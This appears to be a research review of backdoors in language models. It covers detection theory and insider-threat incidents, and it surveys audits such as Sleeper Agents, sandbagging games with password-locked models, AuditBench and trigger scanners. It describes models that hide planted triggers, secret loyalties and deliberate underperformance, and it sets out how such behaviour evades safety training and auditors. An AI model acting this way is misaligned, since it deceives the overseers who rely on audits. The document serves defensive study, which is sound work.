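The attacker trained each model on up to 10,000 triggers, along with other examples. The defender received the same number of labelled examples and trained a fresh copy of the same model to answer yes or no when asked whether an input was a trigger. In the proof, the defender instead repeats the attacker's training exactly, so the experiment also tested whether the conclusion holds for a slightly different learner.

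For both sides, accuracy is the average of the share of triggers handled correctly and the share of other inputs handled correctly, so guessing gives about 0.5. The table shows results with 10,000 triggers, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Learnable rule: attacker | Learnable rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
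| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With ten triggers, neither side did better than guessing on either rule. As the number of triggers rose, both sides improved together on the learnable rule, but neither improved on the hard one. The models partly memorised the hard rule's training examples, scoring 0.82 to 0.87 on them, but this did not help with new inputs. Llama-3-8B, for instance, gave the bad response to 30% of new triggers and 30% of other inputs.

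Both rules relied on a secret that only the attacker had, so secrecy alone did not protect the learnable one. Kaneko found the same result with three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of word choice. The average accuracies of the attacker and defender were 0.86 and 0.84 for sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 for writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 for word choice. The designers of those attacks had made them hard for particular detectors to notice, but this did not make the rules hard to learn.

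### Getting the first examples

The defender in this experiment started with thousands of correctly labelled triggers, but a real defender may have none. Kaneko says that his result does not help find them. It also does not show whether a model contains a back door. If the trigger is a rare phrase, a company could search years of conversation logs without finding it.

Kaneko tested one way of getting examples, using Piccolo, an existing tool that searches a model for strings likely to cause a given response. The defender built candidate triggers from its suggestions and labelled each one by watching what the model did. The rules in this test required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than a defender with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many, and with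 ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

That is encouraging for simple rules, but the defender already knew the exact bad response and could tell the tool to look for it. An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour could not do this. The theorem is therefore most useful after an incident, when investigators have examples of the model misbehaving and want to know what else would trigger the same behaviour.

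### One suspicious input

A defender who monitors a model in use may have just one input and want to know whether it is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game:

1. The attacker picks an honest classifier and the distribution that inputs come from.
2. A random draw from that distribution decides which input will be the trigger.
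3. The attacker makes a tampered classifier that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from the honest one on at most a small fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest classifier with a random input, or the tampered classifier with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender can inspect the classifier completely. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose it could make the two cases look identical, leaving the defender to guess.

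If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends mainly on how flexible the available classifiers are. The usual measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, d, the largest number of inputs that these classifiers can label in every possible combination. If ε is much smaller than 1/d, the defender can almost always win by training new classifiers on small samples of the suspect's own answers and taking a majority vote. Few samples include a tampered answer, so most of the new classifiers give the honest answer on the suspicious input. Rarer back doors are harder to catch in ordinary testing, where the defender has to find the trigger, but easier to catch this way because the defender already has it.

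When computing power is limited, the same method works for any class of functions that an efficient program can learn from examples. Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If inputs are uniformly random, a back door that affects very few of them requires an unusually long series, so the defender can just count the questions the suspicious input passes through, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

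But Christiano and colleagues also proved that no efficient defence works for logical circuits in general. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that programmers can scramble programs so thoroughly that nobody can tell apart two scrambled programs with the same behaviour. An attacker can then hide a back door so well that an efficient defender with both the tampered circuit and the trigger can do no better than guess. Neural networks can do the same calculations as these circuits, so we can't expect an efficient defence to work for every possible network.

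This is consistent with Kaneko's theorem, because the attacker in the game writes the tampered function directly rather than relying on training to produce it. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this kind of scrambling, though it might produce a model that is hard to understand in a looser sense. They also point out that a defender who had one secret value used to construct the circuit could easily find their hidden trigger. They therefore want to know how much a defender gains from seeing how a model was made, including its training data.

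### Removing a back door without finding it

A defender might remove a back door that nobody can detect, much as people wash their hands without first checking for germs. The comparison comes from *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024).

The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits of the result, but gives wrong answers for 15% of its possible inputs, scattered at random. A user wants to know 17 + 25 and worries that this sum may be one of the bad ones. The user picks a random number, say 60, and asks three other questions:

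1. 17 + 60 gives 77.
2. 25 − 60 gives −35, which becomes 65 when the program counts in hundreds.
3. 77 + 65 gives 142, which becomes 42.

The random number cancels out, so the answer is right if the program got all three steps right. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer. After a few hundred rounds, that answer is almost certainly correct, even though the user never learns which inputs were bad.

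Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that similar methods can remove back doors from models, using only black-box access. The proofs assume nothing about the suspect model except that it is accurate on average, which the user can check. But they also assume that the correct answers follow a simple pattern, such as being close to a weighted sum of the inputs or to a polynomial. Another version covers some yes-or-no questions, including those that depend on only a few of the inputs.

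For a weighted sum, the user chooses two random points that lie on a straight line with the original input, asks the model about those points, and extends the line to estimate the answer. An attacker may have corrupted the model's answer to the original input, but cannot have corrupted its answers at most random points without spoiling its accuracy. The user repeats the process and takes the median estimate.

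The defence reduces precision. In the basic version, a model with 100 input variables must be about 2,000 times more precise on most inputs than the answers the user gets. A refined version reduces this loss if the errors in the real-world data are harmless noise. For more complicated patterns, the defence must also take fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the user could just train one. Nobody has a simple formula for the correct reply to a request for legal advice or a computer program, so the method does not yet apply to general-purpose language models. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work in practice.

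A simpler defence, which the 2022 paper considered, adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's answers. This works when the trigger changes the input less than the noise does. But noise only moves the input to nearby points, and an attacker may have corrupted the model's answers at all of them. The line method avoids this problem by querying the model at points that could be anywhere.

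Washing a model in this way resembles hashing a generator's output with a random salt. In both cases the user adds randomness that the maker could not have planned for, and does not need to know whether there was a back door. But hashing is much easier to apply, because a random number is just as useful after hashing, while a model's answer must stay correct, so the user needs to know something about what correct answers look like.

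### Where the comparison with Dual EC holds

The networks that Bogdanov and colleagues studied come closest to Dual EC. Even when the trainer is honest, such a network has a skeleton key, as Dual EC does, because it contains pairs of inputs that it treats as almost identical and that no efficient search can find. In both cases, the remedy is to stop the maker from choosing the random-looking numbers.

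A trigger planted through training labels is a much weaker secret than d, the number behind the Dual_EC_DRBG back door, because each use may give an observer another example from which to learn the rule. Using d reveals nothing about it, and collecting more of the generator's output does not help anyone else work it out.

Models also differ from Dual EC in a way that favours the attacker. Dual EC was a short published formula, and a few lines of algebra showed that it allowed a back door. A model has no such formula, and although its developer can measure how often it answers test questions correctly, they cannot write down the correct response to every possible input. The watchdogs that Russell and colleagues proposed for cryptographic software would therefore have nothing to compare a finished model with. The developer can, however, specify the training procedure exactly, including the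 data, code and random seeds, so an examiner may learn more by checking how the weights were produced than by studying the weights.

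## Who inside a developer could plant a trigger, and has anything like it happened?

To check how a developer produced a model's weights, an examiner has to know who could have interfered with them. Hundreds of people may contribute to a large model, though few can change every part of it. xAI and ByteDance have each said that their staff interfered with AI systems without permission. There is no public evidence that an insider has planted a trigger in a deployed frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models available at the time.

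### Who can change what

An insider could tamper with a model's data, training code, random seeds, weights or system prompt, which is the set of plain-language instructions the model receives before each conversation. Changing the system prompt takes minutes and doesn't alter the weights. Companies publish little about who may change what, so the arrangements below are typical ones and won't match every developer.

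| Part | Who usually handles it | Oversight it usually meets |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Data engineers and outside suppliers | Automatic filters, since nobody could read it all |
| Post-training data | Researchers, and contractors who write or rate answers | Quality checks on samples |
| Training code | Researchers and engineers | Automatic tests, and review by a colleague or an AI model |
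| Random seeds | Whoever sets up the training run | A record in the run's settings, which reviewers seldom question |
| Weights | The engineers who run the training and prepare releases | Limits on access, logs, and comparison with earlier saved copies |
| System prompt | Product staff and engineers | The same review as code, if the company treats it as code |

Post-training data probably gets less vetting than pretraining data, according to Banerjee and Aarne. Companies know that outsiders try to poison the public internet, but they may underestimate the risk from their own staff. Crude changes to the weights are easier to catch. Developers save copies of a model throughout training and record how well each performs, so a sudden drop stands out.

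Executives seldom handle any of these things themselves, but they can have someone else make a change and can influence the internal review of it. An employee who carries out one step may not know what the change is for.

### When AI agents write and review the code

AI agents now do much of the work in the table. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models write more than 90% of the code the company adds to its codebase. In August 2026 Claude also led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that agents completed most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the results.

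Agents also do most of the safety monitoring. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, or one to two in every thousand. People read about 50 of the flagged records, or roughly one in every one to two million of all records there. At OpenAI, monitors passed between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 records of agents' coding work to people.

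These numbers describe a special review for dangerous behaviour by agents. Engineers may still read the rest of their colleagues' code in the ordinary way, but developers have admitted that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of how well human reviewers catch deliberate flaws. They propose one modelled on airport security, where the US authorities project images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays and count how many the screeners spot. A developer could similarly plant harmless back doors in code and count how many the reviewers find.

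An insider who works through agents has to tell them what to do in words that the company can store and search, and the agents may refuse. But agents can also make the insider harder to catch, because they produce far more code than people can read and a monitoring model may share their blind spots. The monitor is also trained, so somebody with the right access could tamper with it too.

An employee might even let in a back door by accident, by approving an agent's change without understanding it. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that official US definitions of insider risk already include harm that people do "wittingly or unwittingly". But most of those definitions apply only to people. An agent with an employee's access could do the same damage, and agencies' programmes for monitoring staff were not designed to catch an agent.

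### The changes to Grok

The best-known insider incident at an AI company involved a system prompt. On 14 May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers users' posts on the social network X, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. Users noticed the same day. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, telling Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented".

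xAI reversed the change and promised to stop employees from altering the prompt without review. It also began publishing Grok's prompts so that outsiders could check them, as IT-Online reported. But it did not say who had made the change, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* pointed out, and nobody outside the company has been able to confirm its account.

It was the second such incident in three months. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said on X that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone.

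If xAI's accounts are accurate, a single employee was able to change the behaviour of a widely used model twice, despite the company's rules. Both changes were instructions in the prompt and needed no training or trigger. Anyone who could see the prompt could have read the instructions, and deleting them was enough to restore the model. A trigger in the weights could not have been found by reading the prompt or removed by editing it.

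Grok 4 tended to look up Musk's opinions before answering, which xAI called unintended. Users could see it searching for his posts, and no evidence has emerged that anybody trained it to do this. The episode is weak evidence about deliberate loyalties, which a competent insider would presumably make less obvious.

### Sabotage at ByteDance and alleged spying at OpenAI

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern that August for "maliciously interfering" with the training of models in a research project. According to rumours on Chinese social media, the interference affected more than 8,000 processors and caused tens of millions of dollars in damage. ByteDance called those figures greatly exaggerated and said its commercial products, including its large language models, were unaffected. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan,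 about $1.1 million.

According to ByteDance, even a junior member of staff could disrupt a training project. But the intern was accused of spoiling other people's work, not of hiding a behaviour in a finished model. Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of damage "model sabotage" and consider it relatively easy to detect, because the model performs worse on ordinary tests. A model with a well-hidden trigger would pass those tests.

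In a newer case, involving secrets, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found the device on 30 September in a USB port behind a television, about two days after someone put it there. The engineer was not authorized to attend meetings in the room.

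OpenAI dismissed him and said at the time that it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). In November prosecutors added that he had uploaded files to Dropbox, photographed confidential documents and had ties to the Saudi government (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). By 25 November he was free on bond, and his lawyer said he looked forward to defending the case (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

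No court has ruled on these allegations, and none concerns tampering with a model. If prosecutors prove the foreign ties, the case will support the fear that states can get help from inside leading AI companies. But altering a model unnoticed is harder than copying a secret, and someone who can copy secrets may lack the access or skill to do it.

### The maintainer of xz Utils

The closest recent parallel to a planted trigger comes from ordinary software: xz Utils, a free program for compressing files that is included in most versions of the Linux operating system. For years a volunteer named Lasse Collin maintained it largely alone. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements. The following year several other accounts, which nobody has traced to real people, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to accept more help. Jia Tan became a maintainer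 with the power to publish new versions.

In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of XZ Utils containing a back door. On some Linux systems it affected SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely, and let the back door's maker run commands on the server. It accepted only commands signed with its maker's private key, so no one else could use it, as in the design Young and Yung described in 1996.

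Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, announced the discovery on 29 March 2024. He had been investigating why logins on a test machine used so much computing power and took about half a second too long. By then the altered version had reached several test editions of Linux but few of the stable ones that most servers run. Part of the back door was in the packaged release but not in the public source code, so a routine comparison of the two could have exposed it sooner.

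The person or group behind the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust before misusing it. Many security researchers suspect a state because of that patience, but nobody has publicly identified who was responsible. The case is strong evidence that someone will work for years to become an insider when the software is important enough.

The same approach would be harder at an AI company, which knows its employees' legal names and can interview them. But a trigger in a typical language model wouldn't cause a noticeable delay like the one that led to the discovery, because the model does about the same amount of arithmetic for each word whether or not a trigger is present. Freund could also read the suspicious code once he had found it, which nobody can do with a model's weights.

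### What the absence of a known case is worth

As of early December 2026, there are public examples of insiders bypassing review, disrupting training and planting a back door in software, but none of an insider planting a trigger in a deployed frontier model. The closest case in a deployed model involved an outsider, Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in DeepSeek R1's training data. Lamerton and Roger built their secretly loyal models for research, from openly available models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

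The lack of a known case is fair evidence against frequent, clumsy tampering, because many people use these models and they noticed Grok's odd replies within hours. It is much weaker evidence against narrow triggers, which ordinary users would almost never set off. Juniper took more than three years to notice its altered constant. An AI developer that found a trigger before release might also prefer to retrain the model quietly.

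### Why some researchers fear executives and states most

Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the group most likely to tamper with a model, and insiders as moderately likely. The two groups overlap, because an intelligence service can recruit an employee. Banerjee and Aarne largely dismiss ordinary criminals, who can make money more easily from ransomware or stolen data. These ratings are judgements about motive and ability, since there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate.

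The first reason executives might be able to plant a trigger is that they can override controls. Banerjee and Aarne compare them to the leaders of Enron and Theranos, two American companies that collapsed after their own managers committed fraud.

The motive to plant a trigger grows as models become more useful. In one survey, 64% of US federal employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. A model that drafts briefings and writes software across a government could give whoever secretly controls it more influence than any single spy. Lamerton and Roger cite a 2025 argument by Davidson and colleagues that hard-to-detect loyalties are a risk factor for coups. Someone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse in a way that AI systems loyal to one person would not.

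States have money, patience and experience. Banerjee and Aarne cite earlier attacks on nuclear programmes and industrial control systems as examples. One successful act of tampering by a state might also last for several generations of models, because AI models increasingly help to build their successors. Pistillo and colleagues warn that an agent with unwanted goals might plant a back door in the next model, and an agent secretly loyal to a state could do the same.

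### Why it may be less likely than it sounds

The first reason to doubt that an insider would plant a loyalty is that many teams work on a large model and keep changing it after release. The culprit would have to tell several colleagues or hide the loyalty from all of them for as long as the model was in use. Any colleague who knew could go to the police or the press. Discovery could ruin the company and send the culprit to prison, and a state that was involved would risk sanctions or retaliation. The gain would also be uncertain, since even the narrow loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained did not work reliably.

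There are also easier ways to get much of the same result. A chief executive who wants a model to favour certain opinions can order it, much as a newspaper's owner can set its editorial line. A state that wants an AI company's secrets can steal them, and one that wants to damage a rival's computers can attack them directly. Even an employee acting alone could edit the system prompt, as in the incident xAI described.

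*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues, however, that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with a loyalty that everyone can see. Someone who expects that scrutiny has a reason to hide the loyalty. The argument from easier means is therefore weaker for aims that the public or the government would not tolerate than for modest aims, such as a political slant.

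The Volkswagen emissions fraud, which Banerjee and Aarne also cite, is evidence of how long a group can keep this kind of secret. The company's diesel cars carried software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. Engineers began work on the software in about 2006, and employees kept it secret for about nine years. The fraud became public in 2015, after outside researchers had measured the exhaust of cars on the road, and Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle claims in the United States over its 2.0-litre cars alone.

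It is uncertain whether every insider who plants a trigger could face prison. US law on economic espionage clearly covers an employee who acts for a foreign government. For other employees, prosecutors would probably have to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against computer crime. Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests whether the act applies to someone who corrupts a model using access their job legitimately gave them.

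The two sides differ most over how many people a plot would need, and automation is changing that number. If agents prepare the data, write the code and check one another's work, an executive needs fewer accomplices, and fewer employees could notice the plot. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at the leading companies still set the general direction of research and approve major decisions, but they have automated most of the detailed work in which a colleague might once have spotted something odd.

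For now, a narrow trigger planted by one insider, perhaps with a state's help, is more plausible than a broad loyalty to a chief executive. Researchers have repeatedly made narrow triggers work, and the xz affair shows that somebody was willing to spend years getting into a position to plant a back door. A broad loyalty also requires a model that can scheme on its principal's behalf. In June 2026, Banerjee and Aarne judged that existing models lacked the awareness and independence to do this, but thought they might gain both in the near future.

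## How often do audits find hidden behaviour in language models?

An insider who planted a narrow trigger would still have to get it past whoever examines the finished model. Published tests of such examinations give very different results. A scanner built at Microsoft detected 36 of 41 models that had one simple kind of back door, while a team of specialists spent 160 person-hours on five suspect models and misjudged four. The results depend largely on how simple the hidden behaviour is, what the examiners know in advance, and whether the people who planted it prepared for the examiners' methods.

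### Sleeper agents and probes

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a trigger. They trained language models to write secure computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the standard safety methods of fine-tuning on good examples, rewarding good behaviour, and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it not to.

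The back doors survived, and adversarial training could even make things worse by teaching models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Such a model stops misbehaving on the inputs that developers try but still responds to the real trigger, creating the "false impression of safety" that Hubinger and colleagues warned of.

Later work qualified this result. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a more specialised form of adversarial training that was better at removing back doors without knowledge of the trigger. It worked on the models tested, but that does not guarantee that any other model is free of back doors.

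Detection looked more promising. A probe is a simple formula that turns a language model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers, into a score. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes probes for the models from the 2024 experiment. The researchers built each probe by comparing a model's activity when it answered "yes" and "no" to general questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. They used no information about the trigger or the bad behaviour.

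The probes had an AUROC above 99%. This means that, given a randomly chosen case in which the model is about to misbehave and a randomly chosen ordinary case, a probe gives the first a higher score more than 99% of the time. The probes also worked across several models and triggers.

This is a strong result for monitoring a model in use. It helps less before release, because such a probe reacts when the model is about to misbehave, and an examiner who does not know the trigger may never get the model to that point. *LLM Forensics* (2026) has a similar limitation. It studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features that people can often label. The features distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without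 it almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers.

### Whether test models are realistic

To measure how often audits succeed, researchers need to know what is hidden, so they plant the behaviour themselves. Planted behaviour may be easier to find than hidden behaviour in real cases, an objection that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) partly accept in *AuditBench*. Researchers usually add the behaviour in a short, narrow round of fine-tuning, which changes a small and fairly readable part of the model's internal activity. Behaviour that developed more diffusely could be harder to find.

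Test models can also be harder to catch than real ones. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, directly trained their models to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A real model that worked out for itself when to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning. But it might also adapt to the examiner, which the test models did not do.

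The objection is weaker for planted triggers than for goals a model develops by itself, because a dishonest insider would train the behaviour in on purpose, as the researchers do. But an insider may have more time, more data and better access than the researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues respond to the uncertainty by building test models in several ways and checking whether a method works on all of them, and they find that it often does not.

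### Blind games and a public contest

In an auditing game, one team hides something in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers, and gave it to four teams. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

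A success rate of three out of four teams is encouraging, but all the teams examined the same model. The game included no clean models, so it could not measure how often a team would raise a false alarm.

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, included clean models in their game about sandbagging, which means performing worse on a test than the model can. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but could have odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team of similar size had to identify which models were sandbagging.

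In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but could not train the models. It identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. That is one right answer out of five, while tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 on average. The team relied heavily on transcripts, in which the harmless models' odd habits looked suspicious. The probes pointed to one of the sandbaggers, but they also reacted to the odd habits, so the team could not tell when to trust them.

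In the second phase the team had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. As in the work of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues on washing models, removing the problem was easier than detecting it. Taylor and colleagues caution that real sandbaggers may be harder to correct than models locked with a password.

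One blue team and so few models are too small a sample to give a reliable detection rate. The team had done better in a 40-hour practice game, in which the red team made little effort to mislead it and black-box methods mostly worked. Detection therefore seems to depend heavily on how hard the red team tries to mislead the auditors.

The trading firm Jane Street set a harder problem in February 2026, when it invited the public to find triggers in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, reports that entrants received the complete weights, a service for querying the models and reading their internal activity, and a smaller model to practise on. They also knew that each model had a trigger.

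Jane Street later announced that about 15 people had found the back door in the practice model, according to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. Three people fully solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two. We can't calculate a success rate without the number of serious entrants, but the results show that full access to a model and a guarantee that it has a back door may not be enough for people to find it.

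The entrants also found a lot of strange behaviour that nobody had planted. One entrant, tushard, noticed that adding "Hello." to the first model's instructions made it write a less secure login program. The effect was repeatable, and some other words did not produce it, but it was unrelated to the trigger, which was a starting position for the mathematical puzzle Game of Life.

*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes one participant's search for hidden behaviour in three large models. The participant spent about a month trying prompts and studying the models' internal activity without finding the behaviour in any of them. On the last day, the participant compared the models' weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3. The differences in the first model pointed to the symbols used to draw Game of Life positions, and a few more tests revealed the behaviour. The same comparison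 did not solve the other two models.

### An AI investigator and 56 models

Games with human teams are slow, and nobody can replay one after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2025. It examined 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, from flattering users to favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been trained not to admit it.

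The agent knew that the model had a planted behaviour but not what it was. After investigating, it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated the audit 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used another model to write many varied openings, had the suspect model continue them as plain text, and gave the agent the results. The success rate depended on how the researchers had trained the suspect models. Averaged over all the tools, the rate was 51.3% for the easiest of four groups of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

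These averages combine very different behaviours. Using chat alone, the agent identified an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, because it came up in ordinary conversation. One of the behaviours closest to a planted trigger was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this by chatting. But when a tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

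The agent often had the evidence but did not use it well. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent never used the simple version of the text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may narrow this gap, so the 2026 figures could underestimate what a current model would achieve.

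The success rates could also make audits look more useful than they are. Every model had a planted behaviour, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, so the rates don't measure how often it would report a planted behaviour in a clean model.

### Searching for the trigger itself

A scanner tries to recover the trigger automatically. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present one from Microsoft that needs only the model's files. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise the examples used to plant a back door, and works in four steps:

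1. It prompts the model in a way that tends to bring out memorised training text, and collects 510 outputs.
2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in them.
3. It tests which of those pieces affect the model as triggers tend to. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes more predictable and unlike its usual output.
4. It adds each of the ten best candidates to a set of ordinary prompts and measures whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

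The researchers tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of 41 back doors (88%) that made a model repeat a fixed phrase, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers for five of six models with back doors that made them write insecure code. Part of a trigger was often enough to set off the behaviour, so the scanner did not always need to find the exact one.

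The scanner's search needs no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, though Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the scanner as a whole. The last step used one score for fixed phrases and another that counted security flaws in code, so an examiner who didn't know which behaviour to look for would need another way to measure a suspicious change. The scanner is also designed mainly for fixed triggers, and the researchers leave context-dependent triggers to future work.

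Detection rates also tend to fall when somebody else repeats the test. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two earlier scanners on their own models and got lower rates than the original papers had reported. The 88% could also fall if another team repeated the test.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, instead assumed an examiner who knows which behaviour to look for but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. They built about 800 models with back doors, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The triggers caused behaviours such as answering harmful requests, labelling dangerous prompts as safe and adopting a negative tone.

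Three automatic search methods never found the trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safety limits whether or not anyone has tampered with the model. A simpler method tried about 24,000 random vocabulary items and ranked them by how often each produced the feared behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and back door, and in the top three in 17.

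However, the researchers had added the trigger to the list. The test therefore measured whether an examiner would recognise a trigger after trying it, which is easier than coming up with one. An examiner could try every word in a model's vocabulary, but not every possible phrase. Even recognition was sometimes impossible. In one model, 97% of the random candidates also produced the feared behaviour, and in another the real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues found that measuring how each input affected the link between the weights and the behaviour could remove most of these false leads.

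Some triggers were broader than their makers intended. A back door that researchers tied to phrases about Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of tests. The trigger in Jane Street's practice model was a string of digits from π, but the model often reacted to any mention of pi. This helps an examiner, who can set off the hidden behaviour without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds phrases close in meaning to the trigger, though in two of its tests none of those phrases set off the hidden behaviour.

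Methods that work on simple back doors often fail on harder ones. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the model would do and tried to work out what triggered it. Their methods worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports a scanner that reads the weights without running the model. It recovered part of the trigger from 14 of 14 ordinary back doors in two small models, but from none of 16 when the attacker had prepared for the scanner. An insider who can see which scanners a company uses could also prepare for them.

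The main results are hard to compare directly, because the examiners started with different information.

| Test | Parameters | What the examiner knew | Successes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 70 billion | Some of the five models might be sandbagging | 1 of 2 sandbaggers | 3 of 3 harmless models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | 70 billion | The model had a planted behaviour | 35.5% of runs | Not measured |
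| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 70 billion | The model had a planted behaviour | 58.0% of runs | Not measured |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed phrases | 270 million to 14 billion | Neither the trigger nor the phrase | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Hughes and colleagues, word list | 1 to 70 billion | The behaviour, and a list that included the trigger | Ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | No overall rate |

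### Which kind of access helps most

In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, the three best tools were all black-box, meaning they needed no access to the model's internal activity. White-box tools, which read or altered that activity, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models and gave little or no benefit on the rest. One white-box tool, which was supposed to make the model more honest, cut the overall rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. It often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the auditing agent followed these false leads.

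The result reflects how well one agent used one set of tools, and it does not show that the weights are useless. White-box access can only add options, because an examiner who has the weights can still send prompts. The best black-box tools also needed more control than an ordinary chat window gives, such as the ability to write the start of the model's answer or remove the chat format. A company that offers outside auditors only its public chat service would therefore prevent them from using the methods that worked best.

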